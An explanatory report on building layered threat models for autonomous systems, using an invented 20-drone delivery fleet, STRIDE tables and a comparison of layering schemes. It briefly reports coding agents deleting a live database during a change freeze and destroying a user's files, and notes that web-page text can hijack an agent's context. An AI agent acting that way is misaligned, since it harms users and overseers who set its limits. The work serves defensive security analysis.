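# Layered threat models for autonomous systems: how they are built and how threats cross between layers

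## Threat modelling and what autonomy changes

A threat model is a written account of what needs protecting in a system, who might attack it, by what routes, and under which assumptions. Engineers use it to decide which defences are worth building, and preferably write it before they build anything. When a system has too many kinds of weakness to consider at once, a layered threat model sorts the threats into layers, such as the machine itself, its operation, the people who use it and the wider world. This report concerns autonomous systems, which carry out a mission with little or no human intervention. Examples include delivery drones, driverless cars, and software agents that book travel and pay for it from their owners' accounts.

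Threat modelling developed around ordinary business software, and most of its vocabulary still comes from there. That vocabulary applies fairly well to drones and agents, but people have less reason to be confident in a finished threat model for an autonomous system, because such systems tend to break the assumptions behind that confidence.

### What goes into a threat model

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by fifteen practitioners, reduces the work to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the result is good enough. Teams usually answer the first question with a diagram. *Threat Modeling*, a guide by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues to the method they used at Microsoft, builds the diagram from four kinds of part: processes that compute something, stores that keep data, flows that carry data, and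 "interactors", the people and outside systems at the edges. Dotted lines called trust boundaries separate what the designers trust from what they don't. An entry point is any place where data or commands cross a trust boundary, and the attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something into the system, change it or read from it. Hernan and colleagues point out that most people trust their dentist with their teeth but not with their car. Trust depends on the task, so deciding where to draw the boundaries takes judgement.

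W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the organisation that sets standards for the web, defines a set of linked terms for describing what could go wrong. An asset is anything of value, and a vulnerability is a weakness in an asset or in the controls around it. A threat is an event that could do damage. An attack occurs when someone, called the threat actor or attacker, uses a vulnerability to make a threat real. The guide uses "harm" for damage to people. Designers also make assumptions, which they often leave unwritten because they feel like facts, such as that the staff are honest, the clock is right, the chip matches its data sheet, and nobody else transmits on this frequency.

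Protecting an asset means preserving particular properties of it, and nearly every security text covers three of them. NIST, the US standards agency, defines confidentiality as keeping to the authorised limits on who may see information, integrity as guarding against its improper change or destruction, and availability as timely and reliable access to it. In a machine that moves, integrity must cover position estimates and steering commands as well as files.

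Autonomous systems call for another pair of terms, safety and liveness, which Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977 for reasoning about concurrent programs. A safety property requires that nothing bad happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined both formally in *Defining Liveness*, treating a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of runs. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into any run in P. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into some run in P. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

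"The drone never flies over the school" is a safety property, while "the parcel eventually arrives" is a liveness property, which no amount of delay can refute. Adding a 40-minute deadline turns the second into a safety property, because once the deadline passes the failure is final. "Safety" here is broader than the everyday sense of nobody getting hurt. Requiring safety alone isn't enough, since a drone without a battery would also never fly over the school. An attacker who wants to ground a delivery service may only need to trigger its safety rules. The UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security (TAS-S), a research programme at Lancaster and Cranfield universities, classifies availability under liveness, and integrity and access control under safety, but doesn't place confidentiality in either category.

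### STRIDE and attack trees

STRIDE is a checklist for finding threats. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg set it out in an internal Microsoft paper of 1 April 1999, which, according to *20 Years of STRIDE*, was the first to give the search for threats a structure. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone or something else), tampering (changing something without the right to), repudiation (doing something and plausibly denying it later), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). Each threat violates a property; tampering, for example, violates integrity. The analyst checks each part of the diagram for the threats that apply to it. All six apply to processes, while tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to flows and stores, and spoofing and repudiation apply to interactors. Hernan and colleagues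 work through the example of a firm whose sales staff send accounting files to a central server. Somebody could alter or read the figures on the way, or block the server on the last day of the quarter. A salesperson could overwrite a sale and deny having done it. A rival firm could pose as the server. The checklist is useful because it also finds ordinary threats like these. However, the analyst applies it to one part at a time, and Hernan and colleagues admit that nobody can yet show that parts which each resist spoofing still resist it once joined together.

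An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. That goal is the root, and below it are the ways of reaching it: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or arranging for a faulty installation. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. Eavesdropping on the combination is an AND node, because the attacker must both listen in and get the owner to say the combination aloud. Once every leaf has a cost, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the employee were paid enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack would still cost only $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to make threats. Attack trees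 can also expose assumptions. Schneier notes that a tree for the e-mail encryption program PGP might show that its security depends on nobody successfully bribing the programmers.

*strideSEA* (2025), a method for evaluating a system's security, uses STRIDE to identify threats, then attack trees to show how an attacker could carry out each one. Working through one STRIDE category at a time also keeps the trees from growing too large.

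### Perception, cognition and decision

An autonomous system is built around a loop. In *TAS-S video*, a recorded introduction to the programme, principal investigator Neeraj Suri divides this loop into perception, cognition and decision, which together cover sensing, communication, control, navigation and adaptation. Perception turns raw signals into a description of the surroundings, for example by identifying a patch of pixels as a power line 30 metres ahead. Cognition combines that description with the map, the mission and reports from other machines to estimate where the machine is and what is about to happen. Decision picks an action and sends the commands to the motors. The machine moves, its sensors pick up a slightly different scene, and the loop runs again.

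An attacker can disrupt this loop by corrupting a machine's measurements, without touching its code. All three routes rated highly feasible in the drone attack tree from *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) work this way: electromagnetic interference that distorts the gyroscope's readings, fake satellite signals, and tampering with the position messages that drones send one another. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) argues that in camera-based machines such errors usually spread, because perception feeds directly into planning and control with little or no human oversight. The capacity to check for errors is also limited. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of workshops, points out that the loop has strict deadlines and that defences compete with it for processing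 and power.

### What a security guarantee rests on

Suri describes a security guarantee as having three parts: assumptions about what can go wrong, a model of the system, and a property derived from them, such as that outsiders can't read the messages. For the guarantee to carry over to a real deployment, the assumptions and the model must be valid and complete, and the model must include the assets, the operations and the environment. Everything in the model, including attackers, must also behave as the model describes. But attackers can ignore the assumptions, or read them and look for a false one, which Suri thinks gets easier the more assumptions a designer states. The W3C editors quote a shorter version of this point, "Attackers simply ignore your threat model".

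The engineer has shown that assumptions A and model M together imply property P. If A is false, the proof is still correct and P may hold by luck, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it. The argument probably doesn't need the assumptions to be complete. They have to cover only what could make P fail, and a cautious designer can assume an attacker more powerful than any real one. The worry about stating assumptions is hard to reconcile with an old design rule, repeated by Hernan and colleagues, of supposing that attackers already have the source code and the specifications. Keeping the assumptions private mostly hides them from colleagues who could have spotted a false one.

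Designers cannot simply drop assumptions about the environment, because some guarantees are impossible without them. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose specification requires that it never hits a wall. A program that tries to build a controller from this specification reports that none exists, because nothing in the specification stops a wall from moving and hitting the robot. Adding the assumption that walls stay put, which a human engineer would make without noticing, allows the program to find a controller. An attacker can then defeat the guarantee by violating the assumption, for example by pushing a rack into the aisle.

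Designers might reasonably ignore a flaw that chance would trigger once in a billion runs, but Hernan and colleagues observe that an attacker can create the conditions that trigger it. According to Suri, security works well in structured environments, where designers know the model and the assumptions, and engineers can already secure a particular car or drone for a particular mission, though at considerable expense. Securing systems in less structured settings remains difficult.

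The owners of an office database can more or less describe the setting it runs in, but Topcu and colleagues expect autonomous systems to work in places that lack clear boundaries, change over time, sometimes abruptly, and may contain adversaries. For parcel drones in a city, Abeywickrama and colleagues mention wind gradients and other drones in the same airspace. They consider how to specify what a drone should do in situations beyond the limits of its training an open problem. Nobody can list all such situations. Topcu and colleagues recommend the more modest course of stating exactly what a guarantee covers and how far it holds when the context changes.

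When an autonomous system learns, what engineers knew about it when they verified it can stop being true while it runs. Classical verification checks a fixed property, but TAS-S researchers note that a system that keeps adapting to its surroundings often doesn't behave the same way twice, so a test result may not be repeatable. Topcu and colleagues therefore propose abandoning the sequence of designing, verifying and deploying. Engineers would instead verify provisionally and keep re-checking their assumptions for as long as the system is in use. Learning also gives attackers another way in, because they can corrupt the data the system learns from, an attack called poisoning.

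Autonomy also removes the operator who, with ordinary computers, eventually looks at the alarm. Hamad and Steinhorst (2023), in *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design*, describe the usual security operations centre, whose staff handle incident reports from many machines. A moving vehicle may lose its connection to the centre, possibly because of the attack itself. A large fleet can also produce more data than the centre can process in time, and dealing with an incident sometimes takes days or weeks. Hamad and Steinhorst therefore want each vehicle to have its own means of response, with the centre as a further layer. The vehicle must then assess risks as they arise, because a risk assessment from the design stage is a poor guide. For example, a corrupted satellite position matters little in a car park and a great deal on a motorway. Topcu and colleagues warn that handing control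 between machine and human can itself cause failures, but a person on the spot does bring common sense, such as knowing that walls don't move.

### The drone fleet

Imagine a company that delivers parcels across a town with 20 drones. The company is invented and its numbers are illustrative.

Each drone navigates using a receiver that works out its position from satellite signals and a camera that films the ground and the air ahead. A learned navigation model recognises landmarks and obstacles in the pictures. All 20 drones carry the same model and improve it by federated learning, in which many machines help train a shared model without sharing their raw data. After a day's flying, each drone adjusts its own copy of the model using the pictures it took, then sends only the adjustments to the company's server. The server combines them into a new version and sends it to the whole fleet.

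One remote supervisor watches all 20 drones from a control room. The drones fly themselves, but the supervisor steps in when something looks wrong and can call a drone back or tell it to land. Customers place orders and wait for their parcels. The other people under the flight paths haven't ordered or agreed to anything, and many don't know the company exists.

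## Choosing the layers

Even 20 small drones involve many things to protect or worry about: cameras, batteries, a navigation model, a server, a radio link, a supervisor, customers, a school. Layers shorten the work by grouping parts that have similar attackers and defences. But a team tends to look for threats in the layers on its diagram, so it may miss threats to a part that has no layer. A team has to choose the layers before it starts looking for threats, and researchers have chosen them in quite different ways.

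### The three TAS-S strands

TAS-S began in November 2020 as one of six projects, called nodes, in a UK research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. It split its work into three strands, named "usage", "operations" and "user".

According to TAS-S's *Research Strand 1*, the usage strand had two themes. The first was how to specify the points where machines connect with each other and their surroundings, and how combining machines affects security. TAS-S's *Annual Report 2020-2021* (2021) gives the example of a swarm whose members join, leave, break down or are compromised by an attacker. The researchers wanted to know whether confidentiality, integrity and availability survive those changes. The second theme was decisions that people can explain and verify. The strand later produced a framework for federated learning. The team also developed methods for detecting adversarial attacks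 and tested these methods on a runway landing system.

TAS-S's *Research Strand 2* covers the mission, control and communications of the system in operation. For *Research Strand 3*, on the user environment, researchers studied how individuals change their behaviour around autonomous machines, and whether an operator who no longer takes part in each decision would notice a security breach. They also studied ethics, law and organisational questions, such as who is liable when a private company does public work. Their main partner was National Highways, which runs England's motorways and major roads.

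The "usage" strand mostly concerns specifications, learning and decisions, but its name is easy to confuse with "user" because it suggests people using the machine. The introduction to TAS-S's *Final Report* (2024) also lists the "usage environment" beside the system's assets and operations, as though it meant the surroundings in which the system works. That reading is compatible with the strand's focus if its subject is the system together with a formal description of those surroundings. One way to separate the strands is to assign a question to "user" if a different supervisor at the drone company could change the answer, and to "usage" if only a new specification or a retrained model could.

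TAS-S intended the strands to inform one another. Its 2021 diagram has three columns, with operations in the middle. The usage strand provides foundations for designing operations, and the user strand provides people's responses so designers can take them into account. The researchers planned to move from basic research to applied work and then to trials on testbeds.

The first of these feeds clearly worked. In 2023 Suri, who led the usage strand, and Gokhan Inalhan, who led the control theme within operations, published a joint paper with Burak Yuksek and Zhengxin Yu on federated learning for drones that navigate without satellite signals. Evidence for the other feed is weaker. *TAS-S Overview*, a poster by af Wåhlberg, Ciholas and colleagues, lists questions that link operations to users, such as how a person reacts when an attack disorientates the vehicle and how the vehicle should behave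 so that the person can cope, but does not answer them. In *Towards human centred threat assessment*, May-Chahal, Deville and colleagues report that they were passing their findings on trust and behaviour to the other two strands. Yet in the final report the operations researchers write that they "began to realise" that people have concerns which are hard to put into numbers, and they describe their work on this as their last advance, so the social findings probably reached the engineers late.

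The project ended in October 2024, after 34 people had worked on it and produced 62 publications. Suri led it until March of that year, and Corinne May-Chahal led it for the final months. The scheme is therefore older than most of the work on software agents discussed below, and it was built around vehicles and drones.

### From strands to rings

TAS-S's diagram uses columns, unlike the onion people often picture, with the machine in the middle and society on the outside. Abeywickrama and colleagues, who include a TAS-S researcher, treat security as partly social because it depends on public trust and on what people believe and fear, but they don't describe an onion when they discuss it either. The closest they come to a ring is a passage on governance about an "outer loop", made up of the people who design and deploy a system and the organisation behind them. They think the vast majority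 of system failures start there, though they give no figures.

The "Onion Layer Model" in *A Security Cost Modelling Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) has a different purpose. It breaks an interaction between machines into components, tasks and measurements so that an engineer can add the cost of security to the other costs. A closer match is the three-layer model in *Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), although it leaves out people. Its core layer is everything inside the vehicle's physical enclosure, its interface layer is the vehicle's connections to the outside, and its infrastructure layer includes communication with other vehicles and the roadside.

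This report arranges the TAS-S strands into four rings, which are not part of TAS-S itself. The system layer is at the centre and covers most of the usage strand: the machine, its software, its learned models and its specification. The operations layer surrounds it. The user strand is divided into a user layer, for the people and organisations that operate, supervise or rely on the system, and the wider world, for everyone and everything else.

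There is a good reason to divide the user strand and give bystanders their own layer, which is that the defences available for them are different. One could put pedestrians in the same layer as passengers, and Abeywickrama and colleagues ask in what ways pedestrians count as "passive users" of automated vehicles. But the drone company can train its supervisor, and it can warn its customers through an app or stop serving them. It can do none of this for a woman hanging out her washing under a flight path. May-Chahal and colleagues make the related point that a threat assessment that considers only the technology and an unchanging user can miss risks from shifts in behaviour and in society.

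*On human-centred security* (2024) holds that people judge security from outside the technical system, according to what they expect of it. This is an argument against stopping at the second ring, as some engineers would prefer to do because they can still measure things there. If the drones fully met an error-free specification but also filmed people's gardens, the people in the gardens would be right to say that the company had failed to protect them.

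Turning strands into rings also puts a description and the thing it describes in different layers. The usage strand included a formal specification of the environment. In the rings, that specification belongs to the system layer, while the environment is mostly in the wider world. An assumption in the specification, such as "nobody else transmits on this frequency", can therefore become false because the wider world changes, even if nobody at the company changes anything. It helps to label each assumption with the ring whose behaviour it describes.

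### Three meanings of "layer"

Most published schemes use "layer" for something other than a ring. Even TAS-S used it in two ways. The poster by af Wåhlberg and colleagues shows "four layers of security", called physical, access, network and application. These are levels of a communications system, from the radio channel up to the program that uses it, and are unrelated to usage, operations and users.

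**Containment.** In an onion model, each layer surrounds the one before it. The drone is part of a delivery operation, people run and rely on the operation, and those people live in a town with laws and newspapers. The containment is loose, since a supervisor doesn't physically surround a drone, but a diagram of it can show what lies around each part, who is in charge of it, and whether any part has nobody looking after it. *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues, 2025) divides a driverless taxi service in this way. It splits the whole service into vehicles, back-end computers, depots and a booking platform, then splits the vehicle into its main systems and their functions. It finds that responsibility in such services is often unclear, because different firms supply the vehicle, the self-driving software and the platform.

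**Functional dependence.** In a stack, each layer uses the services of the layer beneath it. The best-known stack is the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model, which divides computer networking into seven layers, from electrical signals at the bottom to applications at the top. *SoK* (2025), a review of security in humanoid robots, adapts OSI into seven layers for robots to trace how a weakness in one layer affects the others. Analysts can use a stack to work out what else becomes untrustworthy if a given part fails or gives false information.

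Hamad and colleagues also describe a stack of layers: physical, network, software and platform, data, and "system of systems". Their example of a car's keyless entry shows why the order matters. The car unlocks when it can communicate with the key, on the assumption that the key must be nearby. A thief can place one radio near the key and another near the car and relay signals between them. In one demonstration, researchers opened and drove away a car whose key was several hundred metres away. They didn't need to break any encryption, because they relayed the real messages unread. Stronger encryption in a higher layer would not help, because the false assumption about distance comes from a lower layer. The remedy is to measure how long the signal takes to travel and check that nobody has tampered with the measurement.

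In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) divide a vehicle by function into layers for the driver's interface, control, decision-making, "knowledge processing", perception and communication. Knowledge processing means combining data from several sensors into one picture of the surroundings. Other designs usually include this step in perception, but Tsai and colleagues separate it to draw attention to attacks on it. They add a cross-layer coordinator that looks for inconsistencies between layers and switches to backup modules when it finds a problem. They say they tailored the scheme to the study of resilience and don't present it as a universal classification.

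MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome), which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, is a stack for software agents. Its seven layers are foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. Security and compliance runs vertically through the other six, so MAESTRO, like the scheme of Tsai and colleagues, has a separate place for issues that span layers.

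A third kind of scheme orders layers by **scale**, from one machine to many, to identify what can go wrong only when there are many. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides software agents into the thinker, which reasons and remembers, the doer, which also acts through tools, and the society, in which many agents work together. The paper follows a single fault, an invented fact, through all three. In a thinker it is a wrong statement, in a doer it becomes a wrong action, and in a society other agents repeat it until it has spread everywhere.

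Abeywickrama and colleagues raise the same question about swarms of robots. Engineers can specify each robot in the ordinary way, but the swarm's behaviour emerges from how the robots interact, so correct specifications for each robot don't guarantee a well-behaved swarm. Part of the difficulty is that the number of pairs that could collide grows faster than the number of robots. A single drone has no such pairs, 20 drones have 20 × 19 / 2 = 190, and a twenty-first drone adds 20 more.

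Two other schemes for software agents don't fit neatly under any of these headings. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) uses four layers: the context an agent reads, the tools it acts with, the state it keeps between tasks, and the ecosystem of plug-ins and outside services. The layers are listed in the order in which an attack might pass through them. This order is chronological, though it resembles a stack because each step uses what came before.

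Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026) propose the 4C Framework in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*. Core is the agent's "digital body", including its memory stores, tools and permissions. Connection is how agents communicate and whom they trust, Cognition is how they form beliefs and goals, and Compliance is law, policy and oversight. Core and Cognition are inside a single agent, Connection is between agents and Compliance surrounds them all, so the layers are divided partly by function, partly by scale and partly by containment. Abuadbba and colleagues call the framework conceptual and leave metrics and tools for later work.

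The table compares these schemes. The last column lists what each scheme has no separate layer for, though its authors may still discuss it.

| Scheme | What the layers hold | Meaning of "layer" | No separate layer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAS-S | Usage: specification, combining machines, learning, decisions. Operations: mission, control, communications. User: individuals, organisations, ethics, law | Research strands, which one can order by containment | Bystanders, who share a strand with users |
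| Hamad and colleagues | Physical: sensors and signals. Network: links between the vehicle's computers. Software and platform: programs and updates. Data: records and personal information. System of systems: vehicles with their back end and partners | Dependence | Passengers, bystanders, law |
| Tsai and colleagues | Driver interface: displays and manual override. Control: steering and brakes. Decision-making: routes and manoeuvres. Knowledge processing: combined sensor data. Perception: detected objects. Communication: links to vehicles, roadside and cloud. Coordinator: consistency and backup | Dependence, with one part that spans the rest | The operating company, suppliers, bystanders |
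| MAESTRO | Foundation models. Data operations: storing and retrieving data. Agent frameworks: software for building agents. Deployment: servers and networks. Evaluation and observability: testing and monitoring. Security and compliance: controls across all layers. Ecosystem: agents in use | Dependence, with one vertical layer | Sensors and motors; people harmed who don't use the agent |
| Xu and Chen | Context: instructions and outside content. Tools: files, browsers, messages. State: history and settings. Ecosystem: plug-ins, marketplaces, services | The order of an attack | The agent's owner, other people affected, law |
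| Abuadbba and colleagues | Core: runtime, memory, tools. Connection: messages and delegation. Cognition: beliefs, goals, plans. Compliance: rules, approval, audit | Mixed | Humans, whom the authors treat as agents among the others |
| Zhang and colleagues | Thinker: reasoning and memory. Doer: tools and actions. Society: groups of agents | Scale and degree of autonomy | Human users and institutions |

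As the last column shows, schemes that grew out of engineering include a layer for people only where they operate the system, if at all. Even the "society" in Zhang and colleagues' scheme consists of agents. Anyone who adopts one of these schemes will have to add the public to it.

The three kinds of scheme can each describe the same incident correctly and still suggest different repairs. Hamad and colleagues describe a breach at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, that became public at the end of 2024. After a whistleblower's tip, investigators found that a debugging feature on one of the company's web services let anybody download a copy of the program's memory. The copy contained keys to other cloud services, and those led to 9.5 terabytes of data on vehicles belonging to about 800,000 customers, including months of location records. In the stack of Hamad and colleagues, this is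 a data-layer problem, which suggests protecting keys better. In the rings, the breach entered through the back-end services of the operations layer and harmed drivers in the user layer. It possibly harmed the wider world too, since some of those drivers probably worked for intelligence services. This account suggests giving the web service a clear owner. A scheme based on scale would draw attention to how many customers a single forgotten setting exposed at once, which suggests keeping less data in one place.

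### How to choose

The choice should start from the decision the threat model has to support. If the drone company wants to know who should be responsible for each threat, containment suits it best, because the rings roughly match the division between the machine's engineers, the people running the service, its users and the authorities. An engineer trying to find out what a false satellite position would corrupt needs a stack. A team that has flown one drone safely for a year and is about to buy 19 more should probably look at scale first.

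A team often needs two of these, and should then draw two diagrams rather than one that mixes them. Hamad and colleagues do this, with a stack first and a containment diagram later. A team's diagrams should use the same names for the same parts, so that readers can find a camera, for example, in both.

Next, each layer needs a rule for what belongs in it. Without one, the same incident can fit more than one layer, as happens in the 4C Framework. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted a live database while changes were forbidden. In the same month, Google's Gemini CLI, another coding assistant, reportedly destroyed a user's files after misreading the result of an earlier step. Abuadbba and colleagues put the first incident under Cognition, as autonomy without effective limits, and the second under Compliance, as action outside the agent's authority, but one could easily swap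 them. This ambiguity does little harm in an article meant to illustrate types of threat, but in a working threat model it might lead two teams to each assume that the other was dealing with the problem. A simple test is to have two colleagues sort the same dozen parts separately, then refine the rule wherever they disagree.

Boundaries between layers are most useful where something passes from one part to another. *SoK* found that security problems in humanoid robots repeatedly appeared at the interfaces between parts. Zhang and colleagues likewise criticise schemes that list an agent's components one by one, because the most dangerous threats often arise where components meet, as when a bad search result misleads the planner. Their criticism applies to any layering, including their own, although their comparison table lists a limitation for every approach except theirs. Analysts using a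 layered model will miss these threats unless they also list the interfaces between layers.

A team can split a layer when its parts face different attackers or need different defences, and merge two layers when they don't. By that test, Tsai and colleagues had a reason to separate knowledge processing from perception, since an attacker might leave the sensors alone and corrupt the way the vehicle combines their data. A company whose drones had only one sensor would gain nothing from this split.

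Some parts, such as the system that monitors all the others, belong to every layer. Giving them their own layer, as MAESTRO and Tsai and colleagues do, at least keeps them on the diagram. But the team should look for threats to that layer as carefully as for threats to the others. Tsai and colleagues warn that a fault in their coordinator could spread through the whole vehicle, because the coordinator influences every other layer.

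### The trouble with rings

The drawback of the onion model is that it suggests attackers start outside and work their way in. Abuadbba and colleagues object to traditional layered defence for this reason. It assumes an intruder, but an agent can cause harm through its own reasoning, and may obey every local rule and still do something its designers never wanted. Hamad and colleagues describe another case that the model doesn't fit, a vehicle that sends false data to the vehicles around it and is already inside the defences because its credentials are valid.

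An attack can also skip rings. Someone in the street who shines a laser into a drone's camera reaches the system layer from the wider world without touching the radio link or deceiving the supervisor. Software agents are even more exposed. Xu and Chen point out that an agent's context places trusted instructions beside text from web pages and e-mails, and that the model can't reliably tell the two apart. So a stranger's web page may reach the innermost layer in one step.

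The rings show only where parts belong. To record how attacks move, an analyst notes the layer where each threat enters and the layer where it does harm. With four layers there are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. In four of them the attack stays in one layer, in six it moves inwards, and in six it moves outwards. A team that only imagined attackers breaking in from outside would overlook all six outward combinations, including the one where a faulty navigation model sends drones down into a playground. The team should also record the attacker's location separately, because someone who aims a laser at a camera may be standing in the street, while the attack enters at the camera.

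This reply answers the logical objection, but diagrams influence people whatever their captions say. A team that keeps proposing defences only for the outer rings could redraw the rings as four columns, much as TAS-S did with its strands, and lose very little. The three-layer vehicle model in *Autonomous Vehicle* keeps its enclosure and still allows that an attacker who breaches the perimeter hasn't necessarily taken over the vehicle, so a model with nested layers can also include inner defences.

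### Sorting the drone fleet

Containment is a reasonable choice for the invented delivery company because its threat model has to cover people who never touch a drone. Its parts could go into the rings as follows.

| Layer | Parts of the fleet |
|---|---|
| System | Airframe, motors and battery; satellite receiver; camera; flight software; each drone's copy of the navigation model; the specification, including the rule against flying over the school |
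| Operations | Delivery missions and routes; control during flight; radio links; the server and its daily model update |
| User | The remote supervisor; customers; maintenance staff; the company's managers |
| Wider world | People below; the school; other aircraft; satellite operators; parts suppliers; the aviation regulator; the local press |

Most of these are easy to place, but the shared navigation model fits two layers. It belongs in the system layer because each drone needs its copy to navigate, and in the operations layer because of the daily federated update. Listing it in only one layer would obscure either the update or the copy on the drone.

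The table deals with this by putting the stored copy of the model in the system layer and the process that updates it in the operations layer, with a note on each entry that refers to the other. The two entries have different threats. Someone who steals a drone overnight and alters its copy of the model misdirects one drone out of 20, while someone who alters the new version on the server misdirects all 20 by the next morning without going near any of them.

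## Finding threats in the machine and its operations

After sorting the drone fleet's parts into rings, a team still has to identify the threats. For the two inner rings, the system and operations layers, it can follow a fairly mechanical procedure because the company owns or rents most of the parts in them and can find out how those parts connect.

### From a list of parts to a list of threats

A system usually has more parts than people expect. Sheh, Geappen and Harriss, in *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems*, distinguish the flying vehicle from the whole uncrewed aircraft system, which also includes the operator's control unit and the software for flight planning, maintenance and logistics. An attacker may target the drone only because it is the least protected device with access to the company's network. Sheh and colleagues also count privacy, reputation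 and the ability to keep operating as assets, although a diagram of the system can't show them.

Next, the team draws the data flows between the parts, which can reveal threats that a list of parts would miss. *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (Yousseef, Satam and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a diagram of the networks inside a Jeep Cherokee. One network joins the engine controls and the anti-lock brakes. It is linked to a second network, which includes the dashboard computer that provides the car's wireless connections. The diagram therefore contains a path from the outside world to the brakes, even though no single part looks alarming. The generic vehicle that Yousseef and colleagues propose for threat modelling has a gateway computer that checks messages before they reach the internal networks. It also has a diagnostic socket through which anyone who plugs in can watch messages and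 send their own.

The team then marks the trust boundaries. In a machine with sensors, some of these are physical. Light crosses one at the camera lens, and radio signals cross one at the antenna. Software engineers rarely mark the lens as a boundary, but a stranger can put things in front of it. Civilian GPS signals carry no authentication (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026, *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*), so the receiver can't verify that they come from a satellite.

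For every flow that crosses a boundary, the team asks what an attacker could forge, alter, block or read. These questions correspond to four of the six STRIDE categories. The team asks separately about the other two, repudiation and elevation of privilege, because they concern the people and programs at either end of the flow. Here are some answers for the invented fleet.

| Flow | Forge | Alter | Block | Read |
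|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite signals to the receiver | False signals give a false position | Genuine signals arrive late and shift the position | Jamming removes the position | Nothing to protect, since the signals are public |
| Surroundings to the camera | A printed picture imitates a landing marker | Stickers change what the model recognises | Glare blinds the lens | A thief takes the drone and its pictures of gardens |
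| Supervisor's commands to a drone | A stranger poses as the supervisor | An order to land arrives with another location | An order to return never arrives | A thief learns where a parcel will land |
| New model from the server to the drones | A false server sends a model | Someone changes the genuine model before it leaves | The drones keep flying with an old version | A rival copies the model |
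| Model adjustments from the drones to the server | A non-existent 21st drone sends adjustments | A stolen drone sends corrupted ones | The server learns only from drones that get through | Adjustments may reveal what a drone photographed |

One cell lists no threat and includes the reason. If it were blank, the next reader wouldn't know whether the team had considered the question.

The questions don't quite cover timing. Hamad and Steinhorst describe attacks on clock synchronisation protocols in which the attacker delays selected messages. The messages are genuine and intact, so a check for forgery or alteration finds nothing wrong, but the clocks drift apart. It is therefore worth asking, for each flow, what happens if the data arrives late.

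### The mission surface and altered signs

TAS-S divides the operations layer into three surfaces: mission, control and navigation, and communication. The researchers wanted to describe each surface's entry points, and the likelihood of attack there, independently of the technology or the mission. That seems realistic for entry points, since a delivery drone and a survey drone both have antennas. Likelihoods probably carry over less well, because more people want to steal a delivery drone's parcels than a survey drone's photographs.

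The mission surface is where the machine decides what to do and carries it out. The drone company's assets on this surface include the delivery addresses, the routes, the rule against flying over the school, and the criteria for abandoning a delivery. An attacker might change a route on the server or arrange a scene that leads the drone to a bad decision. Engineers normally respond to a new weakness by monitoring the system and sending out patches, but TAS-S notes that unreliable connections make this harder for moving machines.

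Altered road signs are the best-known case. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe stickers, designed by Eykholt and colleagues (2018), that caused image-recognition models to mistake a stop sign for a different sign. The stickers worked on several models and cameras, though their effect varied with lighting, angle and distance. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues report success rates of up to 91.49% for stickers of this kind covering no more than 5% of the object. Their table gives maximum or typical experimental results, so 91% is not the chance that a sticker will fool a car on an ordinary street.

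Drones have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that patches covering less than 1% of an image could defeat object detectors used on drones, and that a patch designed for one detector often worked on others. However, they added the patches to the images digitally. A real patch on a roof would crease, fade and appear at odd angles. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they call for tests with three-dimensional objects.

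An attacker can disrupt a vehicle with an object that is neither hidden nor disguised. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues include an attack in which a harmless object makes the planning software so cautious that the vehicle needlessly stops or takes a detour. Somebody could do this to the drone company by leaving an object on a customer's landing spot every afternoon.

### Control, navigation and false positions

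The control and navigation surface includes everything that keeps the drone stable and on course: its estimates of position, speed and tilt, the map, the commands to the motors, and the limits within which the controller can recover. TAS-S's *RS2* (2023), a poster on the operations research, proposes that this surface should alert the mission surface when an attack pushes the drone beyond those limits. The mission software could then abandon the delivery and look for somewhere to land.

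Some threats depend on where the designers put the controller. In a design by Tian and colleagues (2022), which Lopez Pellicer and colleagues discuss, the drone sends its camera pictures over Wi-Fi to a controller that sends back steering commands. An attacker who controlled the link could change the commands by altering the pictures too slightly for a person to notice. If the controller were on board, the pictures would not travel over that link.

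Spoofing, or sending false satellite signals, threatens almost any outdoor machine. A receiver that locks on to a stronger false signal will calculate whatever position the attacker chooses. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues cite Horton and Ranganathan (2018) for a spoofing attack on a drone, which can change the drone's apparent location and may let the attacker steer it. Jamming, which only drowns out the real signal, can also do serious damage. Yao and colleagues mention a drone show in Hong Kong where it caused 46 drones to crash. A drone can react to the missing position that jamming causes, but spoofing leaves it with a position that looks normal.

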